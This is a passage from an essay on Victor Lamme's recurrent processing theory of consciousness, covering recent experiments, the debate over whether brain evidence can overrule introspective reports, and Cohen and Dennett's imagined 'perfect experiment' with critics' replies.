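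Block found a possible model in a 2015 experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. They showed each eye a different set of moving dots, and all the dots changed direction every 300 milliseconds. When the two sets had different colours, participants noticed each time one eye's dots replaced the other's. When the colours were the same, participants could hardly tell these switches from the regular changes of direction, though separate tests indicated that they were still seeing one set at a time. Scans showed a prefrontal response to the noticeable switches but not to the inconspicuous ones.

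Block takes this as some support for the view that experience does not depend on the prefrontal cortex, but grants that scans may be too coarse to detect such small differences. The experiment also does not separate experience from access, as Lamme needs. People had access to the dots throughout and could have reported any change, but they did not know which changes were switches between the eyes. The experiment therefore separates seeing a change from noticing what kind of change it is, which is a smaller distinction.

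### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent test compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results for the Cogitate Consortium in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions before neutral teams collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while the researchers recorded their brain activity by three methods.

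Workspace theory did poorly on two predictions. Its supporters expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Electrodes in the prefrontal cortex detected the first burst, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 electrodes showed both. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether people were seeing a face or an object, but little or none about which way a face was turned, although people plainly saw that too. Visual areas at the back of the brain carried both kinds of information.

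Integrated information theory predicted that early and higher visual areas would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. They had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, so they may have missed longer-lasting synchrony.

Lamme's theory also places the content of visual experience in the visual areas, and the results agree with that. Ferrante and colleagues regard the prediction about lasting synchrony as more specific to integrated information theory, so its failure does not directly refute Lamme. It does raise a question for him, though. If seeing consists in recurrent processing, that processing should last as long as the seeing does, but people went on seeing the image after the measured exchange between areas had died down.

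Most importantly, the participants attended to every image and saw it clearly, so every case was Stage 4 and no result could show whether Stage 3 is conscious. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since planned experiments on monkeys and mice to compare the same two theories.

Claire Sergent's group challenges Lamme more directly. In their earlier experiment, a late cue made people notice a faint patch, but it might have done so by starting recurrent processing in the visual areas, which would fit Lamme's theory. Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, tried to rule this out by masking the stimulus before the cue. They showed a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols. About a fifth of a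 second after the written word disappeared, people heard a word that was either related to it, as "porcupine" is to "hedgehog", or unrelated.

After a related word, people were better at detecting a written word and identifying it. They were no better at saying whether it was in capitals or where on the screen it had appeared. Rimsky Robert and colleagues infer that the meaning of the word became conscious after the mask had destroyed its visual details. If so, awareness of a stimulus does not have to arise from recurrent processing in the visual areas, although Lamme's theory seems to require that it does.

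Lamme could answer that his theory is about seeing. A person who knows that the word was "hedgehog", but doesn't know where it was or what it looked like, may have had a thought about the word without any visual experience of it. The experiment is good evidence that people can access a word's meaning without accessing its visual details. It counts against Lamme to the extent that accessing the meaning in this way is a way of seeing the word.

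Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested the four stages more closely in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*. They compared masking with the attentional blink, in which people who have just spotted one target in a rapid stream often miss another that follows within half a second. Masking should interrupt recurrent processing in the visual areas, while the attentional blink should leave much of it intact but stop it from spreading, producing Stage 3. In earlier comparisons, masking usually made people perform much worse than the attentional blink did, and that alone could have explained the difference in their brain activity.

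Noorman and colleagues therefore adjusted the mask until thirty people did equally well in both conditions. Participants had to detect an illusory triangle, which appears when the wedges cut out of three black discs line up. The researchers trained a computer program to tell from scalp recordings whether the triangle was present. They took a signal at 200 to 250 milliseconds, mainly over visual cortex, as a marker of local recurrent processing, and another at 375 to 475 milliseconds as a marker of its spread to frontal and parietal areas.

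Masking reduced the earlier signal much more than the attentional blink did. It eliminated the part of that signal specific to the illusion, on which the blink had no detectable effect. The later signal fell by about the same amount in both conditions. These markers are indirect because they rest on timing and position on the scalp, but the four-stage model predicts this pattern.

People's accuracy, and how well their confidence matched it, followed the later signal. A workspace theorist can conclude that experience also depends on the later stage, since people with more local recurrent processing were no better at detecting the triangle. Lamme can reply that accuracy and confidence measure access, so they would follow the later signal even if people in the attentional blink had a fuller experience of the triangle than people who saw it masked. Noorman and colleagues don't choose between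 these interpretations, and propose using the same markers in experiments without reports.

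## Whether there can be experience that its subject cannot access

Lamme wants brain evidence to correct what people say about their own experience. The Danish neuroscientist Morten Overgaard, another commentator on the 2010 article, objected that using brain signals to overrule people's reports would be circular. Scientists know that a signal goes with seeing only because it goes with what people say they saw, so the signal cannot be stronger evidence than the reports are.

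Lamme replied that researchers need introspection at the start, to establish the extreme cases that nobody disputes. After that, he would give it the same weight as other kinds of evidence. He had already called for this equal footing in 2006, before the commentaries.

Lamme is more aggressive in the 2010 article. He writes in the abstract that we do not know what we are conscious of, and presents introspection mainly as what has misled the field. The announcement of a later lecture at the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters, DNVA's *Public lecture* (2022), goes further and describes neuroscience as a better judge of what you are conscious of than you are, though the organisers may have chosen those words. If introspection is an equal partner, other evidence can outweigh it on a particular question, but if neuroscience is the better judge, it should win whenever the two conflict.

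### Can a measure be better than the reports behind it?

A measure that was first checked against people's reports can sometimes be used to correct those reports. The first makers of thermometers could check them against little except people's sense of hot and cold, yet people soon used the instruments to correct that sense. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, and everyone trusts the thermometer instead. Errors that vary from person to person and from trial to trial tend to cancel out, so a measure based on many reports can be more reliable than any one of them.

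Averaging reports does not remove an error that everybody makes every time. If people always answer "no" about things they experienced without attention, a marker derived from those answers will contain the same mistake, and Overgaard is right about that case. Lamme tries to avoid this problem by taking the marker from the extreme cases, where he trusts the reports, and then applying it to unattended objects. He has to assume that what separates seeing from not seeing in the extreme cases also separates them for unattended objects, which is much the same circularity as in Block's methodological puzzle.

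Thermometers also passed independent checks, since ice melted at the same reading day after day. Lamme's nearest equivalent is perceptual organisation, which seems to accompany recurrent processing and which researchers can partly measure without asking people whether they saw anything. This check is weaker because researchers also learned from reports that this kind of organisation goes with seeing.

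The argument about reports continued in 2025 between some of the same people. Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, answered a study by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues. Fahrenfort had earlier written with Lamme. The study asked people to rate how clearly they had perceived something and punished them with sounds or the loss of money. The punishments changed people's criteria, meaning how clear a thing had to be before they gave it a particular rating. Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded that subjective measures do not reliably measure what researchers intend them to. Sandberg and Overgaard agree that the study demonstrated the change in criteria, so the dispute is about what follows from it.

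A made-up example shows why this matters for brain research. Suppose a picture produces a response in visual cortex whose strength on each trial is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally common. If people say "seen" whenever the strength is 4 or more, the "unseen" trials have strengths of 1, 2 and 3, averaging 2. If people become more cautious and say "seen" only at 8 or more, the "unseen" trials have strengths from 1 to 7, averaging 4. The measured response to unseen pictures has doubled, although the visual cortex responds to the pictures exactly as before.

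This gives Lamme some support, since it provides a definite reason to distrust a plain "no". But it also supports Overgaard's original complaint, because the brain measurements were what went wrong. Overgaard has long argued that any indirect measure shares the weaknesses of the reports that researchers used to validate it, and prefers to improve the reports, for example by letting people choose between no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear one. Finer scales help when people are unsure, but the problem of criteria remains because a person still has to decide how much counts as a glimpse.

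### The painkiller

Giving introspection and neural evidence equal weight does not settle what to conclude when they conflict. In Shanahan's example, patients take a painkiller and report relief, but the Stage 3 activity that accompanied their pain continues. If Stage 3 activity is enough for experience, these patients are still in pain and do not know it.

That is very hard to accept. Lamme's general answer to Shanahan does not help here, because the case depends only on patients being sure that nothing hurts, not on an exact boundary between local and widespread processing.

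The case is also a problem for Lamme's account of blindsight. He believes blindsight patients when they say they see nothing, because their lack of access is permanent. Patients on the painkiller can turn their full attention to the place that used to hurt, as often as they like, and feel no pain there. If the drug cuts off access for as long as it works, Lamme should believe these patients too, and then Stage 3 activity is not sufficient for pain.

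A more ordinary case would support Lamme's view better. Someone with a headache may forget about it during a film and notice it again when the film ends. This person resembles the one who misses an unexpected shape while counting letters, and arguably their head kept hurting during the film. Lamme's view is most plausible for information that people could use but are not using, and much less plausible for information that they try to use and cannot.

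Lamme could instead deny that such a drug is possible, predicting that anything that removes pain so completely also stops the recurrent processing that matters. If he were right, the patients' reports would agree with the theory. Recordings from patients who had taken a real painkiller could prove him wrong.

### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett imagined an ideal experiment, however unrealistic the surgery, that would put brain and report in sharper conflict. They drew from it a conclusion about a whole family of theories. These included the theories of Lamme and Block, of the neuroscientist Semir Zeki, who holds that separate visual areas each produce a small consciousness of their own, and of Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who held that a stimulus becomes conscious when the group of neurons representing it wins a competition with other groups.

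1. Surgeons isolate the areas of a patient's visual cortex that deal with colour. These areas go on responding exactly as they did before, but they can no longer send signals to higher areas.
2. The surgeons leave the areas for motion, brightness and object recognition connected in the normal way.
3. The patient looks at a red apple. The colour areas respond normally, so whatever a particular theory requires for an experience of red is present. If two theories require incompatible things, we can imagine a different patient for each.
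4. The patient recognises the apple, concentrates on it, and says that it has no colour.
5. The patient does not react to the red in any other way. If that shade used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because an emotional reaction is one of the functions that the surgery has cut off from the colour areas.
6. A theorist who separates experience from access must nevertheless hold that the patient is experiencing red and cannot access the experience.

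Cohen and Dennett object that the patient's denial cannot refute the theory, because the theorist will count the patient as another example of experience without access. They ask what could disprove such a theory if the perfect experiment could not.

Cohen and Dennett consider whether the colour area might have an experience of its own, as people sometimes say of the right hemisphere in split-brain patients, and lack only a way to express it. They imagine connecting the area to a loudspeaker. This would produce no reports of colour, because a loudspeaker cannot select a thought, decide how to describe it or start to speak. A device that could do all this probably would produce them. On their account, the connection to that device would have made the colour information conscious, and the area would have had no experience beforehand.

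Cohen and Dennett are surely right about the bare loudspeaker, since we can learn nothing from its silence. But the more elaborate device does not support their view over Lamme's. He could say that its reports are the first evidence of an experience that had been there all along. No report made after the connection can show what things were like before it, so Cohen and Dennett face the same problem here as the people they criticise.

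Cohen and Dennett's other case shows that they do not identify consciousness with behaviour. Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and most can move only their eyes and eyelids. Cohen and Dennett say that a patient who lost even those movements would still be conscious, because the patient could attend to a voice, keep some of the words in working memory, and act on them if the paralysis went away. They require information to be available to enough high-level functions, whether or not it leads to behaviour.

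This definition of access is sensible, but it means that Cohen and Dennett cannot object in general to extending a marker from people who can report to cases without a report, as Lamme does. No behaviour would reveal that the fully locked-in patient was conscious. A scientist would have to look for the brain activity that accompanies attention and working memory in people who can speak, and infer that it means the same thing in the patient. Lamme's extension is riskier, because the locked-in patient still has all the functions that people who can speak have, and knows what he or she is experiencing.

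### Does untestability follow?

Cohen and Dennett conclude that no evidence could confirm or refute a theory in which experience and cognitive function have separate bases in the brain, and that all such theories are therefore outside science. Their argument requires the assumption that scientists can learn about experience only through the products of cognitive functions, such as speech and button presses. It also requires that experience without access leaves no trace in those products, and that a theory must be testable to be scientific.

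Few scientists would dispute the last assumption. The one about evidence is true at the start of research, but it need not hold later. As Cohen and Dennett point out, even a person who says "I saw all the letters" has accessed that impression in order to mention it, so the remark cannot be a direct observation of experience without access. But scientists have found good reasons to believe in things they could not observe directly. In 1800 William Herschel put a thermometer just beyond the red end of a spectrum, where nobody could see any light, and found that it warmed up. Physicists later accepted infrared as light because it behaves like visible light. Similarly, a theory that starts from reported experience might give good reasons to believe in experience that nobody reports.

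Cohen and Dennett could answer that infrared warmed the thermometer, whereas an unaccessed experience would have no effects beyond those of the brain activity. But for Lamme the experience is the recurrent activity, which affects other neurons. He still has to show that this activity deserves the name "experience", because its effects alone do not establish that.

The inference from one experiment to all possible experiments is weaker. Lamme's theory makes predictions that researchers can check, and work on perceptual suppression and masked words has already challenged it. The perfect experiment shows only that a denial from a patient with isolated colour areas would not test the theory.

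Cohen himself later investigated how experience relates to function. From 2022 to 2024 he directed a project at Amherst College on whether consciousness relies on the same neural mechanisms as attention, language and working memory. The project's funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, describes it in *Can consciousness be separated from function in the brain?* If it is an open question for neuroscience whether the mechanisms are the same, a theory on which they differ can hardly be unscientific for that reason alone.

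Cohen and Dennett's view faces the same difficulty as their opponents'. If no evidence could show that the patient experiences red, none could show the opposite either, so the claim that all experience involves access would be no easier to test than Lamme's claim that some does not. They can still reasonably say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to add a new kind of consciousness, but that argument is about which view to start from, not what science can study.

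### The patient and the scientists

Fahrenfort and Lamme replied in *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology* (2012) that a science of consciousness has to explain what experiences are like. Cohen and Dennett answered in *Response to Fahrenfort and Lamme* (2012) with an imaginary conversation. The two scientists tell the patient that he is conscious of the apple's redness. He says that it looks grey and asks why they think otherwise. They say that they can detect recurrent processing in his colour areas, and that this correlates with awareness. The patient wonders whether his failure to see red might be a sign that local recurrent processing is not enough for awareness.

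It sounds ridiculous for scientists to tell someone that they are wrong about their own experience, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubted that this settles anything. He changed the example to a disagreement about an apple. Scientists in another room tell someone that there is an apple on the table two feet away, but the person sees only an empty table. The scientists put the apple there themselves and are watching it with several cameras. This situation is also bizarre, and one's first thought may be that the cameras are broken. But the person might be under a hypnotic suggestion, or might be looking with one eye while somebody keeps the apple in that eye's blind spot. Then it would be sensible to believe the scientists. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of reports of experience, and that whether to believe the scientists depends on how good their measure is and whether there is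 a plausible explanation for the person's mistake.

He is right that a sincere report does not automatically settle the matter. But we can check a camera without asking anyone what they experience, whereas scientists relied on people's reports to learn that recurrent processing goes with seeing red. Schwitzgebel holds that a theory based on many reports can still overturn a single one, and in general it can. However, all those earlier reports came from people whose colour areas were connected to the rest of the brain. This patient's are not, and Lamme and his critics disagree about whether that connection matters for experience, so the earlier correlation is a poor guide to this case.

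The patient's denial is not much of a guide either. Even if he experiences red, he will deny it, because the colour areas cannot pass anything on to the areas that produce speech. His denial is therefore equally likely whether or not he experiences red, so it does not change the odds that he does. The conversation is persuasive because we normally assume that people's reports depend on their experience, but the surgery has removed that dependence.

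In a note that Schwitzgebel published for them, Cohen and Dennett said that they had never made the subject's words the final test of consciousness. People often overestimate what they know about their own experience, as change blindness shows, and scanners pick up activity in the primary visual cortex that nobody can report. They argued that science already has two well-established categories: experiences that people can access and unconscious processes that they cannot. Anyone who proposes experiences without access has to say what makes them experiences. They also asked whether Lamme and Block, if they mean the states that Dehaene's group calls "preconscious", have done anything besides rename them.

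This is a better challenge than the charge of untestability. Lamme does describe the same states as Dehaene, but he adds that they involve experience. His evidence is that they resemble ordinary seeing in their recurrent processing and perceptual organisation. That resemblance gives his claim some support, but the support would be stronger if anyone could explain why those shared features are the ones that matter for experience.

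Cohen and Dennett make their task easier, though, by describing unaccessed experience as something people would not realise they were having even if asked directly. This fits the patient with the isolated colour areas, and perhaps G.K., who denied seeing the face on the left. It does not fit the ring of coloured objects, because you could have named almost any of them if asked at the right moment. Schwitzgebel drew a related distinction in response to their note. He found it easy to believe that a person might fail to access an experience in particular circumstances, but thought it would take a powerful argument to show that there are experiences nobody could access under any conditions or with any training. Block's claim about overflow requires only that people sometimes fail to access experiences they could have accessed in other circumstances.

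### Function is broader than access

In the 2018 review that found the behavioural results compatible with both views, Phillips further objected that the perfect experiment counts at most against consciousness that has no function. But Block and Lamme defend consciousness without cognitive access, and a state can have effects without entering working memory or being available for reasoning and report.

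Cohen and Dennett use "access" more broadly than Block does, as the part of the experiment about emotion shows. If the surgery were less thorough, the sight of red might still make the patient tense, although he could not say that he saw red or think about the colour. Cohen and Dennett count this as access, however crude, because tension can affect motivation and decisions, a point Dennett repeated in a later footnote. On Block's definition it would not be access, because the colour has not reached the small store from which people report. Cohen and Dennett's claim that every testable experience involves access therefore holds only if "access" means almost any influence on the rest of the mind. Block could accept the claim in that sense and still believe in overflow.

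Phillips's objection seems correct, and it leaves the original argument working only against experiences that affect nothing, which hardly anyone in this debate believes in. Lamme connects recurrent processing with learning and with the organisation of what we see. Research on such effects will not by itself support him, because unconscious processes have effects too. A masked stop signal, for example, slows people down without their seeing it. If red made the patient tense, the tension would show that information about the colour had reached the systems for emotion, but Lamme and his critics could still disagree about whether the patient had any experience of the colour.
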